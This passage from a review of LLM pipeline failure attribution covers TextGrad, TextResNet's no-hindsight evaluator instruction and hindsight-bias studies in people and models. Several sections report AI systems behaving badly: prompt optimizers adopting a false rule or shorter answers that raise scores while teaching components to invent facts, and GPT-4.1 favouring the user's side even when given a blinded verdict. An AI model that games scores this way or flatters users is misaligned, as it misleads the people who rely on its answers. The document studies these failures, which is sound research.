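| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| ReTAS (trained Qwen3-4B) | 71.2% | 61.4% |

Prompting the three larger models to act as both a defensive executor and a critical observer changed their accuracy by about three points or less. The exception was Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose accuracy on Spider rose to 55.6 percent.

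To train ReTAS, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write worked examples in three stages. Each example starts with a reaction typical of a role, such as a reviewer calling the executor's answer completely wrong. It then checks that reaction against the retrieved evidence and ends with a verdict. Examples that started from opposite roles had to end with the same verdict. Li and colleagues trained the model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the format, matching the label and answering the original question correctly.

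The training also made ReTAS's verdicts depend less on its role. On FinQA, ReTAS blamed the evidence when acting as executor and the executor when acting as observer in 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 22.7 percent for the untrained model prompted to take both roles. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for matching the label, the figure rose to 16.8 percent. On the ambiguous two-agent traces, this kind of reversal fell from 29 in 100 to 11 in 100 with the version trained on FinQA.

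The comparison favors ReTAS, because it had trained on questions from the same collections and the larger models had not. The uneven mix of labels also makes the Spider result less convincing. Of the 1,034 Spider test cases, 672 are correct runs, 278 are internal faults and 84 are external faults. If the accuracy covers all of them, always answering "correct" would score 65.0 percent and beat every model in the table. If it covers only the faults, always answering "internal" would score 76.8 percent. The FinQA result is more convincing, because the most common label there covers only 42.1 percent of the test cases, or 63.6 percent of the faults.

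### Blame in a failed team effort

A component without the necessary facts is somewhat like a weak member of a team, who may do everything possible and still contribute little. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested how ten language models assign responsibility in such a team. The models read about two contestants trying to lift a box together. Each contestant had a strength, the most force they could exert, and an effort, the share of that strength they used. The lift succeeded if the combined force they exerted at least equaled the weight of the box.

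The models rated each contestant's blame for a failure, or credit for a success, from 0 to 10. Xiang and colleagues compared the ratings with seven formulas for assigning responsibility. People's ratings on the same task best fit a formula that combines how hard the contestants tried with how much harder they could have tried. Most of the models' ratings best fit one based on force alone.

Suppose one contestant has a strength of 2 and uses all of it, while another has a strength of 8 and uses a quarter. Both exert a force of 2, so a rule based on force treats them alike, even though the second could have pulled four times as hard. An evaluator that judged components this way would consider only what the answer writer contributed to the result, not whether its input allowed it to contribute more.

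The models' ratings differed from people's mainly when the lift failed, and even the small models came close when it succeeded. Larger models came closer to people on failures too, though force still gave the best fit for most of them. The ten models date from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o period, and newer ones may do better. The task was also easier in one respect than reading a trace, because the prompt stated each contestant's limits, whereas an evaluator has to work out what a component lacked.

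### How often evaluators of real pipelines make the error

Nobody appears to have measured how often evaluators of real pipelines blame a component for a fact that was not in its input. Scores on failure attribution benchmarks, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, combine this error with every other kind of wrong verdict.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) is the closest to this problem among studies of realistic records. It examined medical decisions that AI systems made as a patient's results arrived. A language model judged whether each decision could have harmed the patient. The judge saw the patient's final diagnosis, which the system under review had not seen, but none of the test results that came after the decision. Its prompt included rules against hindsight. It rated 50.0 percent of decisions potentially unsafe, while clinicians reviewing a sample rated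 23.5 percent so.

The clinicians also knew the final diagnosis, so the gap does not isolate the effect of hindsight. The diagnosis may have influenced the model more than it influenced them, or the model may have applied a stricter definition of harm. The clinicians gave a lower harm rating to 71.0 percent of the decisions that the model placed in the most severe category. Their standard is also uncertain, because when ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, they agreed only slightly better than chance on which ones carried moderate or severe potential harm.

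Li and colleagues' data would allow a more direct measurement of misplaced blame. Their FinQA and Spider test sets contain 361 cases in which the second component lacked evidence it needed. A developer needs to know how many of these a model wrongly labeled as internal faults, which overall accuracy does not show. A researcher could set aside the cases in which the component invented something, then have a model judge the rest once with the reference answer and once without it. The share of cases judged to be internal faults would be the rate of misplaced blame, and the difference between the two conditions would show how much of it came from seeing the answer.

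## The instruction not to blame unseen facts, as used in TextResNet

Developers can tell an evaluator not to blame a component for facts the component was never given. Huang and colleagues did this in TextResNet, a prompt optimizer they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Its evaluator is a language model that examines a pipeline's components one at a time, and the evaluator's prompt includes a one-line warning that names hindsight bias. The warning is part of a larger redesign of an earlier optimizer, TextGrad.

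### Criticism passed backward through a pipeline

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) borrows its method from the training of neural networks. Training software starts from the error in a network's output and works back layer by layer, computing how to change each number in the network to reduce that error. These directions for change are called gradients. In a pipeline of language models, the parts to change are prompts rather than numbers, so TextGrad uses written criticism in place of gradients.

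In the simplest case, a model answers a question using a prompt, and a second model call evaluates the answer. TextGrad then makes three more calls. The first criticizes the answer based on the evaluation, the next uses that criticism to explain how to improve the prompt, and the last rewrites the prompt.

The same procedure extends to longer pipelines. Let v be any text in the pipeline, such as a prompt or a component's output, let w be a text that a component produced directly from v, and let L be the final evaluation. The criticism of v is

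∂L/∂v = ⋃ ∇(v, w, ∂L/∂w), taken over every such w

The fractions are an analogy, and nobody calculates them. The symbol ∇ stands for a call to a language model that reads v, w and the criticism of w, then writes a criticism of v. The union sign means that v gets one criticism for each place where the pipeline used it. The model works backward from the final evaluation, so each criticism depends on the criticism of the next text in the pipeline.

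This works well for a single prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o's criticism to raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.8 to 91.9 percent at counting objects and from 72.9 to 81.1 percent at grade-school mathematics. Only one prompt could have caused each failure in those tests, so there was no need to work out which component was to blame.

In a pipeline, a component may have done nothing wrong, but TextGrad's instructions make little allowance for this. Under them, the model must explain how to improve the text it is given, and may stay silent only when that text is "already working well". The examples given are a perfect score and an accurate response. The museum's answer writer was truthful, but its run failed, so a model following these instructions would criticize it.

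*How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) points out a related weakness in the formula, which is that the criticism of one input ignores the component's other inputs. For example, an evaluator could criticize an answer writer's prompt without checking the page that came with it. The prompts Yuksekgonul and colleagues printed are better than the formula in this respect because they include the component's instructions, input and output together.

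### Three faults in long chains

Huang and colleagues argue that TextGrad fails in longer pipelines because its criticism mixes a component's own mistakes with mistakes in its input. They describe three faults that result:

- Signal blockage: the criticism becomes so general on its way back that the component that caused the error cannot act on it.
- Downstream over-correction: a later component that did nothing wrong has to make up for an earlier error.
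- Upstream pollution: criticism of a later component's mistake reaches an earlier component that was working, and changes its prompt.

All three could happen in the museum pipeline. Signal blockage would be telling the retriever to "find more relevant information" when it needed to look for a page on the museum's history. Over-correction would be telling the answer writer to supply a year that the page lacks. If the page had given the year and the answer writer had missed it, telling the retriever to find better pages would be pollution.

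Over-correction follows when an evaluator blames a component for a fact it never received. Pollution comes from the opposite mistake, excusing a component that had what it needed. A warning against blame could reduce over-correction while increasing pollution, so a fair test has to measure both.

*Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives a similar account of signal blockage. Each criticism has to include everything said about later components, so the messages grow longer and more distorted, and compressing them removes the detail that made them useful. According to the paper, this problem can start in chains of 10 to 20 components. The longest pipeline in Huang and colleagues' main tests has five components.

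### The four steps in the evaluator's prompt

TextResNet's evaluator receives one component's role, instructions, input and output, a note on how the pipeline later used the output, and the criticism passed back from the next component. For the last component, the criticism comes from comparing the pipeline's answer with the reference answer.

The evaluator in TextResNet receives less information than one that reads the whole trace, which makes it easier to check what information the component had. But Huang and colleagues did not blind the evaluator to the reference answer, which can still reach it through criticism from later components.

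The prompt asks the evaluator to work through four steps.

| Step | Instruction | Result for the museum's answer writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the component did not strictly follow its instructions, the fault is local | It followed them |
| 2 | If the input was "physically insufficient" for the desired output, the fault is upstream | The page has no opening year, so the fault is upstream |
| 3 | Avoid hindsight bias about facts that the component did not receive | Its failure to answer 1974 does not count against it |
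| 4 | Distinguish a format error, a hallucination and missing information | Missing information |

Step 3 forbids blaming a component "for not knowing facts that were not provided in the context". In the museum case it leads to the same verdict as step 2, but it could still help an evaluator that gets step 2 wrong. If the evaluator has mistaken the founder's retirement for a clue to the date, the warning might prompt it to check again. This can work only if the evaluator can still tell what the page provided, which hindsight makes harder.

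The word "context" is also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues sometimes use it for the shared store of all outputs, but the evaluator sees only the fields that the component received, so it will probably take "context" to mean those fields. Even then, an evaluator that follows the instruction literally will excuse too much. A component that writes code should know common programming functions from its training, whether or not its input explains them.

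Steps 1 and 2 also leave a gap. Suppose the answer writer's prompt instructed it to give the first year on the page, and the page mentioned the founder's retirement in 1973 before the museum's opening in 1974. The writer would answer 1973. It would have followed its instructions and had enough information, so neither step would assign the fault, even though an optimizer is meant to repair bad prompts like this one.

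Huang and colleagues do not define the three categories in step 4. The evaluator's answer also has no place to record which one applies, so the distinction can affect only how the evaluator words its criticism.

### How a verdict changes a prompt

The evaluator's answer has a LOCAL section for criticism of the component under review and an UPSTREAM section for criticism of earlier components. The evaluator can also write STOP_GRADIENT under UPSTREAM, which ends the backward pass at that point. Separate rules cover how to fill in the two sections.

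| Main cause of the failure | LOCAL | UPSTREAM | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's own output | Criticism | STOP_GRADIENT | The optimizer stores the criticism for this component, and earlier components receive none |
| The component's input | Empty | Criticism | The optimizer stores nothing for this component, and the evaluator turns to the one before it |

These rules ask what caused the failure, so they would catch the bad prompt that steps 1 and 2 miss.

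The rules given to the evaluator do not cover mixed faults, although Huang and colleagues describe one elsewhere in the paper, in which an answer writer receives incomplete evidence and then invents the rest. The evaluator has to identify the main cause, and the rules spell out only the cases where the fault is entirely local or entirely upstream. If the museum's answer writer had invented 1968, an evaluator following these rules would have to either ignore the invention or stop the message about the missing page. The paper's algorithm can store local criticism and pass on upstream criticism from the same verdict, so adding a rule to fill in both sections when both are at fault would fix this.

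The prompt also has no rule for a failure that no component caused. If no page in the museum's collection gives the year, the evaluator should leave the LOCAL section empty and write STOP_GRADIENT. The format permits that combination, but the prompt includes no instructions for when to use it.

A local verdict has two effects. It supplies text for rewriting the component's prompt, and it makes the optimizer more likely to choose that component for rewriting. If ρₖ is the number of local criticisms that component k has collected since its last rewrite, the chance of choosing it is

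P(k) = exp(ρₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ρⱼ/τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the optimizer favors the component with the most criticism. In a made-up example, four components have 3, 1, 0 and 0 local criticisms, and τ is 1. The optimizer would choose the first component 81 percent of the time and the second 11 percent. One additional, mistaken criticism of the second would raise its chance to 25 percent.

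Huang and colleagues call this count an unbiased estimate of how much each component contributes to the overall error. The estimate is unbiased only if the evaluator's verdicts are right on average. An evaluator that blames answer writers too readily will cause the optimizer to rewrite their prompts too often.

The model call that rewrites the chosen component's prompt has instructions to ignore upstream feedback, look for patterns across the batch of criticism, and, if the component hallucinated, add firm prohibitions such as "NEVER make up facts".

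Huang and colleagues defend the stop signal with a simple mathematical model. Suppose each component adds irrelevant criticism, or noise, with variance σ² to the message traveling backward. Without a stop signal, the variance after k components is kσ². Now suppose the evaluator blocks the noise with probability p at each component. The variance becomes

Vₖ = (1 − p)(Vₖ₋₁ + σ²)

which levels off at σ²(1 − p)/p however long the pipeline is. With p = 0.5 the limit is σ², compared with 10σ² after ten components without blocking.

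The model does not account for useful criticism being blocked. An evaluator that always wrote STOP_GRADIENT would have p = 1 and remove all the noise, but earlier components would never receive criticism of their mistakes. With an evaluator that wrongly blocked valid criticism 10 percent of the time at each component, only about 66 percent of that criticism would get through four components (0.9⁴).

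### The Chevrolet engine question

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on one question from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The question is which medium-duty truck engine Chevrolet also put in its intermediate and pony cars. The reference answer is the Chevrolet Big Block, but the pipeline answered the Chevrolet small-block V8.

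| Component | Criticism under TextGrad | Criticism under TextResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Answer writer | Review which engine family suits heavier-duty uses | None, because the answer was faithful to the hints |
| Hint writer | Distinguish Chevrolet's engine families more specifically | Name the exact engine family when the evidence gives it |
| Search stage | Improve the retrieval of Chevrolet engine types | Search for "Chevrolet Big Block heavy-duty engine" |

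In an example of downstream over-correction, TextGrad criticized the answer writer for an error that was already in its hints. TextResNet passed the criticism back upstream instead of applying it to the answer writer. The no-hindsight line should produce this outcome, but step 2 or the rules for the two sections could have produced it without the line.

TextResNet stopped blaming the answer writer for not knowing the answer, but its criticism of the search stage in effect repeats the same hindsight error. It faults the search stage for not looking for "Big Block", which is the reference answer the search was meant to help find. The fair test is to judge the search stage by what a competent component could have searched for using only the user's question. Such a component might have tried "Chevrolet medium-duty truck engines", but it would have had no reason to single out the Big Block.

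The search instruction is also hard to turn into a better prompt. The retriever in this pipeline is a search tool with no prompt, so any correction has to go into the prompt of an earlier component, such as the keyword extractor. The optimizer must also leave specific names out of new prompts, so without "Big Block" the advice becomes something like "search for exact engine families", which is only slightly more useful than TextGrad's version.

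The hint writer received criticism and also passed criticism back, so the evaluator reported a mixed fault here despite the missing rule. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the retrieved passages mentioned the Big Block. If they did not, the hint writer could not have named it, and its only fault would have been steering the answer writer toward the small-block.

### Scores on four tasks

Huang and colleagues tested TextResNet on four pipelines that Wu, Sarthi and colleagues had built to test their own optimizer in *Optimas* (2025). The pipelines cover HotpotQA, programming tasks (BigCodeBench), medical questions (PubMedQA) and searches of a biomedical database (STaRK-Prime). The table shows the scores Huang and colleagues report, and also includes the earlier optimizer's scores. All scores are out of 100.

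| Method | HotpotQA | BigCodeBench | PubMedQA | STaRK-Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized prompts | 33.92 | 34.15 | 57.34 | 39.76 |
| HBC | 21.16 | 27.78 | 58.80 | 36.95 |
| DSPy | 44.90 | 33.81 | 60.26 | 41.40 |
| TextGrad | 24.86 | 35.71 | 56.96 | 41.31 |
| TextGrad with summarized criticism | 24.12 | 35.12 | 56.12 | 40.72 |
| TextResNet | 46.23 | 37.86 | 60.31 | 41.75 |
| OPTIMAS | 50.48 | 38.92 | 69.13 | 50.54 |

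HBC trains components to imitate outputs from successful runs. DSPy, as used here, tries different instructions and keeps those that score well. It does not need to decide which component caused a failure.

The paper emphasizes TextResNet's lead of 21.37 points over TextGrad on HotpotQA. But TextGrad scored 9 points below the unoptimized prompts, so much of that lead comes from TextGrad making the prompts worse. TextResNet gained 12.31 points over the unoptimized prompts and 1.33 over DSPy. The HotpotQA test set had 100 questions, so getting one question entirely right instead of entirely wrong adds one point. On PubMedQA, TextResNet led DSPy by 0.05 points. Its lead on BigCodeBench was larger, at about 4 points.

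A method that does no attribution came close to TextResNet on three of the four tasks. Attribution may still be useful, but it is unlikely to provide a large benefit on those tasks.

TextGrad's poor result may have causes other than misplaced blame. In these tests, TextGrad tried its candidate prompts on separate questions and kept the best. If the candidates included the original prompts, a fall of 9 points is surprising and could reflect a weak implementation or an unlucky choice of prompts. Optimizers also fail fairly often. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six other methods on four single-component tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 49 percent of the 72 runs scored below the unoptimized prompt.

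In the same study, all six methods helped on one task, which required a structured output format that the model could produce but did not use by default. Something similar may have happened on HotpotQA, which is scored by F1, a measure of the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. If the reference answer has three words, a correct twelve-word answer that includes all three scores only 0.40, while the three words alone score 1. Wu and colleagues found that their own optimizer had learned to favor short outputs and had written a length limit into a prompt. TextResNet could also have gained points by shortening answers, without blaming the right component more often.

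The scores for HBC, DSPy and TextGrad match Wu and colleagues' figures to two decimal places on all four tasks, so Huang and colleagues apparently copied them instead of rerunning the methods. Small differences in setup could account for some of the gap.

The TextResNet paper leaves OPTIMAS out of its main comparison because OPTIMAS needs training data and GPUs, while TextResNet only calls existing models. It estimates that OPTIMAS would reach about 27 on HotpotQA with the roughly $20 that TextResNet needed. The cost argument is reasonable, but OPTIMAS scored higher on every task with its full budget.

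### Which parts of TextResNet helped

In an ablation study, researchers remove or add parts of a system to see what each contributes. Huang and colleagues started with TextGrad and added four changes, one after another.

| Version | HotpotQA | Change | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 24.86 | | 35.71 |
| + each component adds to earlier outputs instead of rewriting them | 32.15 | +7.29 | 36.07 |
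| + the evaluator separates local from upstream criticism | 36.69 | +4.54 | 36.50 |
| + the stop signal and routing of criticism | 37.71 | +1.02 | 36.70 |
| + more frequent rewriting of components with more local criticism | 46.23 | +8.52 | 37.86 |

The no-hindsight instruction is part of the evaluator's prompt, which was presumably introduced with the change that added 4.54 points. That change also introduced the other three steps and the split between local and upstream criticism. No version removes only the no-hindsight instruction, so its effect could be positive, zero or negative. Other researchers have run controlled tests of similar instructions, but not in this pipeline.

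The order of the changes also matters. The last change gave the largest gain, 8.52 points, but it works by counting the evaluator's local verdicts. Some of that gain may depend on the verdicts being accurate, and some may come from concentrating the rewrites on fewer components. The first gain, 7.29 points, is the least certain because it is the difference between a new run's score and one that apparently came from another team's experiment.

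Replacing the evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, changed the HotpotQA score little. The score rose from 46.23 to 47.20 with the stronger GPT-4o and fell to 45.10 with Claude 3 Haiku. Perhaps all three models were good enough at assigning blame, or accurate blame may contribute less to the score than the rest of the design does.

Huang and colleagues attribute the large gain on HotpotQA to how strongly its components depend on one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had also expected strong dependence on HotpotQA, but found almost no interaction between prompts. They tried every combination of ten prompts for one component and ten for another, and the best prompt for one hardly depended on the prompt chosen for the other. The two findings are compatible, because an answer writer can depend completely on the facts it receives and still have one best prompt, whatever prompt the component before it uses.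 But the second finding suggests that developers could often improve each prompt separately.

### Whether the verdicts were right

Huang and colleagues also examined the evaluator's verdicts, because scores show little about blame. In one experiment, they shuffled the first component's outputs within a batch of HotpotQA questions, so the second component received a well-formed question from a different run and the components after it worked from the wrong material. When judging the answer writer, the evaluator correctly attributed the error to an earlier component in 96 percent of cases.

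Every true label in this experiment is "upstream". An evaluator that always gave that verdict would score 100 percent but never find a local fault. To rule this out, the experiment needed a second batch with correct inputs and deliberately damaged outputs. If the evaluator called 96 percent of the first batch upstream and 90 percent of the second, it would barely be distinguishing the two.

The evaluator apparently did not always answer "upstream". It sent most criticism upstream during the first ten steps of optimization and gave more local verdicts during the last ten. Huang and colleagues interpret this shift as the system sensibly repairing early components first, but they had no true labels for the verdicts, so it shows only that the evaluator's answers changed.

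The shuffled inputs were also an easy case for the no-hindsight instruction, because material about an unrelated question is visibly wrong. Hindsight is more dangerous when the input is relevant but lacks only one fact, as the museum's visitor page does.

In the second, more informative check, four PhD-level annotators read the criticism from 50 HotpotQA optimization runs and sorted each message into one of four classes.

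| Class of criticism | TextGrad | TextResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Signal blockage | about 35% | about 5% |
| Downstream over-correction | about 25% | about 7% |
| Upstream pollution | about 15% | about 3% |
| Clean | about 25% | about 85% |

Over-correction is the paper's closest measure of misplaced blame, though it includes components that faithfully repeated a false statement as well as those that lacked a fact. It fell from 25 to 7 percent, and pollution fell too, so the evaluator did not simply excuse every component. These results are the best evidence that TextResNet assigns blame more fairly than TextGrad.

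Over-correction fell by about 72 percent, compared with 80 percent for pollution and 86 percent for blockage, the other two faults. It was the most common fault left in TextResNet, even though the evaluator's prompt includes a line written to prevent it.

The annotators disagreed on only one case before discussion, so they applied the categories consistently. But Huang and colleagues do not mention hiding which method wrote each message, and annotators could easily have recognized TextResNet's messages by their separate LOCAL and UPSTREAM sections. Their definition of signal blockage also favors messages that contain the answer. They give "improve retrieval of Chevrolet engine types" as an example of blocked criticism because it lacks the keyword "Big Block". An annotator using that standard could label a message clean because it gave the search stage a fact that only the evaluator had.

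Wu and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. They asked GPT-4o to compare two possible outputs of a component and choose the one more likely to improve the pipeline's final result. It was right 49.5 percent of the time on average and exactly 50 percent on HotpotQA, no better than chance. A small model trained for the task averaged 78 percent. Choosing between two outputs differs from explaining a known failure, but both require judging how a component affects later steps.

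### What happens when the wrong prompt changes

A prompt cannot supply a fact that is missing from the evidence. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), a study of when prompt optimization helps, concludes that tasks limited by missing knowledge need better retrieval or a larger model. Huang and colleagues accept the same limit. If the optimizer rewrites the museum's answer writer because of a fault in the retriever, the answer can at best state more clearly that the fact is missing, and the retriever's fault remains.

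The rewrite can also do harm by teaching a component to hide the fact that information is missing. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, traced one such rule from a mistaken criticism to the final prompt. Their puzzles involved people who either lie or tell the truth, and the correct answer about a person was sometimes "unknown". In one batch, the model answered "unknown" every time. A second model, which served as critic but did not have the reference answers, stated that three people in one puzzle were all telling the truth, although the puzzle did not determine whether one of them was. The next message generalized this into a claim that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt included the rule "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely".

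The false rule improved the score because it made the model almost never answer "unknown", which was seldom the right answer. When the criticism was based on the true answers instead, the prompts usually contained milder and more accurate advice, and the model went back to giving up too early.

An optimizer that keeps whichever prompt scores best could adopt a harmful rule in the museum pipeline for the same reason. Suppose it tests two prompts on 20 questions whose pages lack the date. With the first, the answer writer reports that the date is missing and scores zero on all 20. With the second, it guesses a year and might be right once, so the optimizer would keep the second prompt even though the other 19 dates are false.

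Other experiments by Melcer and colleagues suggest that bad criticism often does little damage to the score. They deliberately gave the optimizer wrong reference answers on three sets of questions, and accuracy was not significantly lower than with correct answers. They think the optimizer mostly teaches general habits, such as working step by step or keeping answers short, and learns little from individual questions. If so, an evaluator's mistakes about particular failures would often have no effect on the final prompt.

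Those experiments used a single component and could reliably detect only large effects. The wrong answers were also mostly arbitrary, so they shared no pattern that an optimizer could learn. Hindsight errors, however, are all biased in the same direction. An evaluator that faults an answer writer twenty times for not giving a date produces the kind of repeated pattern that TextResNet's optimizer looks for.

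Task scores cannot show how much harm this does, because inventing an answer can raise them. A direct test would give the component questions whose evidence lacks the answer and compare how often it invents one before and after optimization. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison for TextGrad or TextResNet.

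## Whether telling an evaluator to ignore what it knows works

A no-hindsight instruction, such as the line in TextResNet's prompt, asks an evaluator to judge as if it lacked information it has. Psychologists have tried such requests on people since the 1970s, with little success. Researchers have recently tried them on language models, and the results depend on the model and on what the instruction asks it to do.

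### Warnings and jury instructions

*The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* reports Fischhoff's 1977 experiment on warning people about hindsight bias. In it, 109 volunteers saw 27 general knowledge questions, each with two possible answers and the correct one already circled. For example, "Chinese" was circled for the question of whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. The volunteers had to estimate how probable they would have thought an answer if they had not seen the circles.

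One group received only that task. A second group also read that their responses were extremely important and deserved as much attention as they could give. A third read a description of the bias, a worked example, and a request to do everything possible to avoid it. They also read advice to look for reasons that might have favored the wrong answer, but not to overcorrect.

| Group | Average probability given to the correct answer |
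|---|---|
| Did not know the answers | 52.6% |
| Knew the answers, no further instruction | 62.2% |
| Knew the answers, asked to work hard | 61.8% |
| Knew the answers, warned about the bias and advised how to avoid it | 63.1% |

The warning made no measurable difference, although it was far more thorough than TextResNet's single line. The figure for people who did not know the answers comes from an earlier experiment, so the exact size of the bias is less certain than the finding that the three groups who knew the answers had similar results.

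Jurors' work is closer to failure analysis, because they decide who was at fault and the law tells them which information to use. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 students a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could hire a winter operator for $100,000 a year to prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. The operator was therefore worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

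Some students acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after the city had decided against it and a flood had damaged a bakery. All the students heard nearly identical testimony.

| Group | Students who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
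| Jurors with an added warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

In the warned group, the judge told jurors that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defense attorney also asked them to imagine that no flood had happened. These additions lowered the share of jurors who blamed the city by less than two percentage points.

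The judge told every juror to assess the chance of a flood from the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now." That instruction is very close to the one in TextResNet's prompt, but the jurors were still more than twice as likely as the committee to favor hiring the operator.

However, the two groups of jurors were small, and the margin of error on the difference between them is about 27 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Michael Conklin reaches a more hopeful conclusion about jury instructions in *I knew it all along*, whose subtitle refers to their "promising effectiveness."

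Legal training does not seem to remove the bias either. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a study of professional judges. Judges who knew that harm had occurred thought they would have foreseen it much more clearly than judges without that knowledge actually did. They were also more likely to find negligence, although their task was to judge from the standpoint before the harm occurred.

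### Asking for reasons

Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that their warning failed because jurors could listen to it without doing anything. They note that urging people to try harder, making the task more personally relevant and paying for unbiased answers had all failed in earlier studies. The techniques that partly worked required people to produce something. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, for example, participants had to give reasons why other outcomes might have occurred.

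Slovic and Fischhoff found a similar partial remedy in 1977. They asked people who had learned a study's result to explain how the opposite could have happened. This made the known result seem less inevitable but did not eliminate the bias. The technique could also backfire, because people who struggle to think of another outcome may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual one was bound to happen.

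Fischhoff himself suggested asking, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?" He had no evidence that this worked. For the museum pipeline, the evaluator would ask whether the founder's retirement in 1973 would have seemed just as good a clue if the reference answer had been 1976. It probably would have, which shows that the line about the retirement does not single out 1974.

Another possibility is that people can ignore information but often choose not to. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that people can often disregard information when they want to. It cites an experiment with 571 participants in which a judge gave a reason for ignoring incriminating evidence. This view fits Aiyer and colleagues' finding that most people think a rater should take outcomes into account. It fits less well with Camerer and colleagues' experiment, in which participants lost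 money by failing to ignore what they knew.

If the argument is partly right, a no-hindsight instruction should include the reason for it. An evaluator's prompt could explain that the feedback will be used to rewrite the component's instructions, and that blaming the component for a missing fact may teach it to invent one. TextResNet's line gives the rule without this reason. Nobody appears to have tested whether adding the explanation helps a language model.

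### Models told to ignore a fact

Researchers can test a model's attempt to ignore a fact more precisely than a person's, because they can run the same model on a prompt that never included the fact. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this with GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. The facts to ignore were a person's race and gender in the first experiment and the user's side of a dispute in the second, not the outcome of a failure.

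The first experiment used 65 scenarios in which someone had to make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, one for every combination of two genders and four races, making 520 prompts. A ninth version left out race and gender and used "they." The model's answer to that version was the blinded answer, which it should also give to the other eight if it succeeds in ignoring race and gender.

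Christian and Mazor measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no," in units called logits:

logit = ln[P(yes) / P(no)]

The table shows the average distance between a model's answer and its blinded answer, so lower is better.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender given, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
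| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted version placed later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

All five instructions moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The request to answer as if the facts were unknown, which is the closest to a no-hindsight instruction, moved them furthest. Even a clean version of the scenario did not help while the original was still in the conversation.

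These distances can exaggerate the practical effect. A shift of 3.85 logits takes a model from 50 to 98 percent "yes," but it also takes a model from 99 to only 99.98 percent. The instructions had some benefit, since they mostly reduced the models' systematic preferences for particular groups. But they also made the answers less like those the models would give without the information, partly by making the models more inclined to say yes to everyone.

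In some scenarios the instruction reversed a preference. GPT-4.1 initially favored men by 0.67 logits in a scholarship decision. When told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender, it disfavored men by 1.95 logits. The model seems to have adjusted for a bias without an accurate estimate of its size. An evaluator that tries to correct for hindsight could overshoot in the same way and excuse components that made real mistakes.

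Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, which could not be influenced by anything the prompt left out. The models did not use the tool reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called it for 24 percent of prompts and Qwen for 30 percent. GPT-4.1 never mentioned race or gender explicitly in those calls, but a third of them contained gendered pronouns.

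The models were much better at following a blinded judgment than at imagining one. When Christian and Mazor gave them a properly blinded answer, they usually adopted it. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no longer significantly favored any group.

The second experiment used 60 disputes, such as two roommates' disagreement over washing dishes. The prompts for each dispute included both sides and differed only in which side was the user's and which came first. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher when the position was the user's. Telling it to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, left a significant preference for the user. Telling it not to be sycophantic produced a preference of 5.94 logits against the user.

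Giving the model a blinded answer reduced its favoritism toward the user but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded answer 83 percent of the time when that answer favored the user and 76 percent when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. "Knowingly" may be too strong, since the original prompt was still in the conversation and could have influenced the model without any intention to favor the user. Either way, an evaluator that receives a blinded verdict may override it if the reference answer is also visible.

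*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested hindsight bias directly, on newer models, using 90 everyday situations with two possible results each. A model first estimated how likely a result was. In separate calls, it was told that the result had happened and had to reconstruct a prediction, either with or without an instruction to set the result aside.

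Telling the models to set the result aside lowered the reconstructed estimates by 3.93 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort. Both effects were in the intended direction but below the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. In four of the six setups tested, including these two, estimates made with this instruction averaged slightly lower than those made without knowing the result, so if anything these models overcorrected a little.

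The newer models may be better at ignoring what they know, or predicting an everyday event may be easier than reproducing a decision about a loan. Jhang's models also did not have to blame anyone. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that Christian and Mazor's results apply to every current evaluator.

### Lessons written after bad luck

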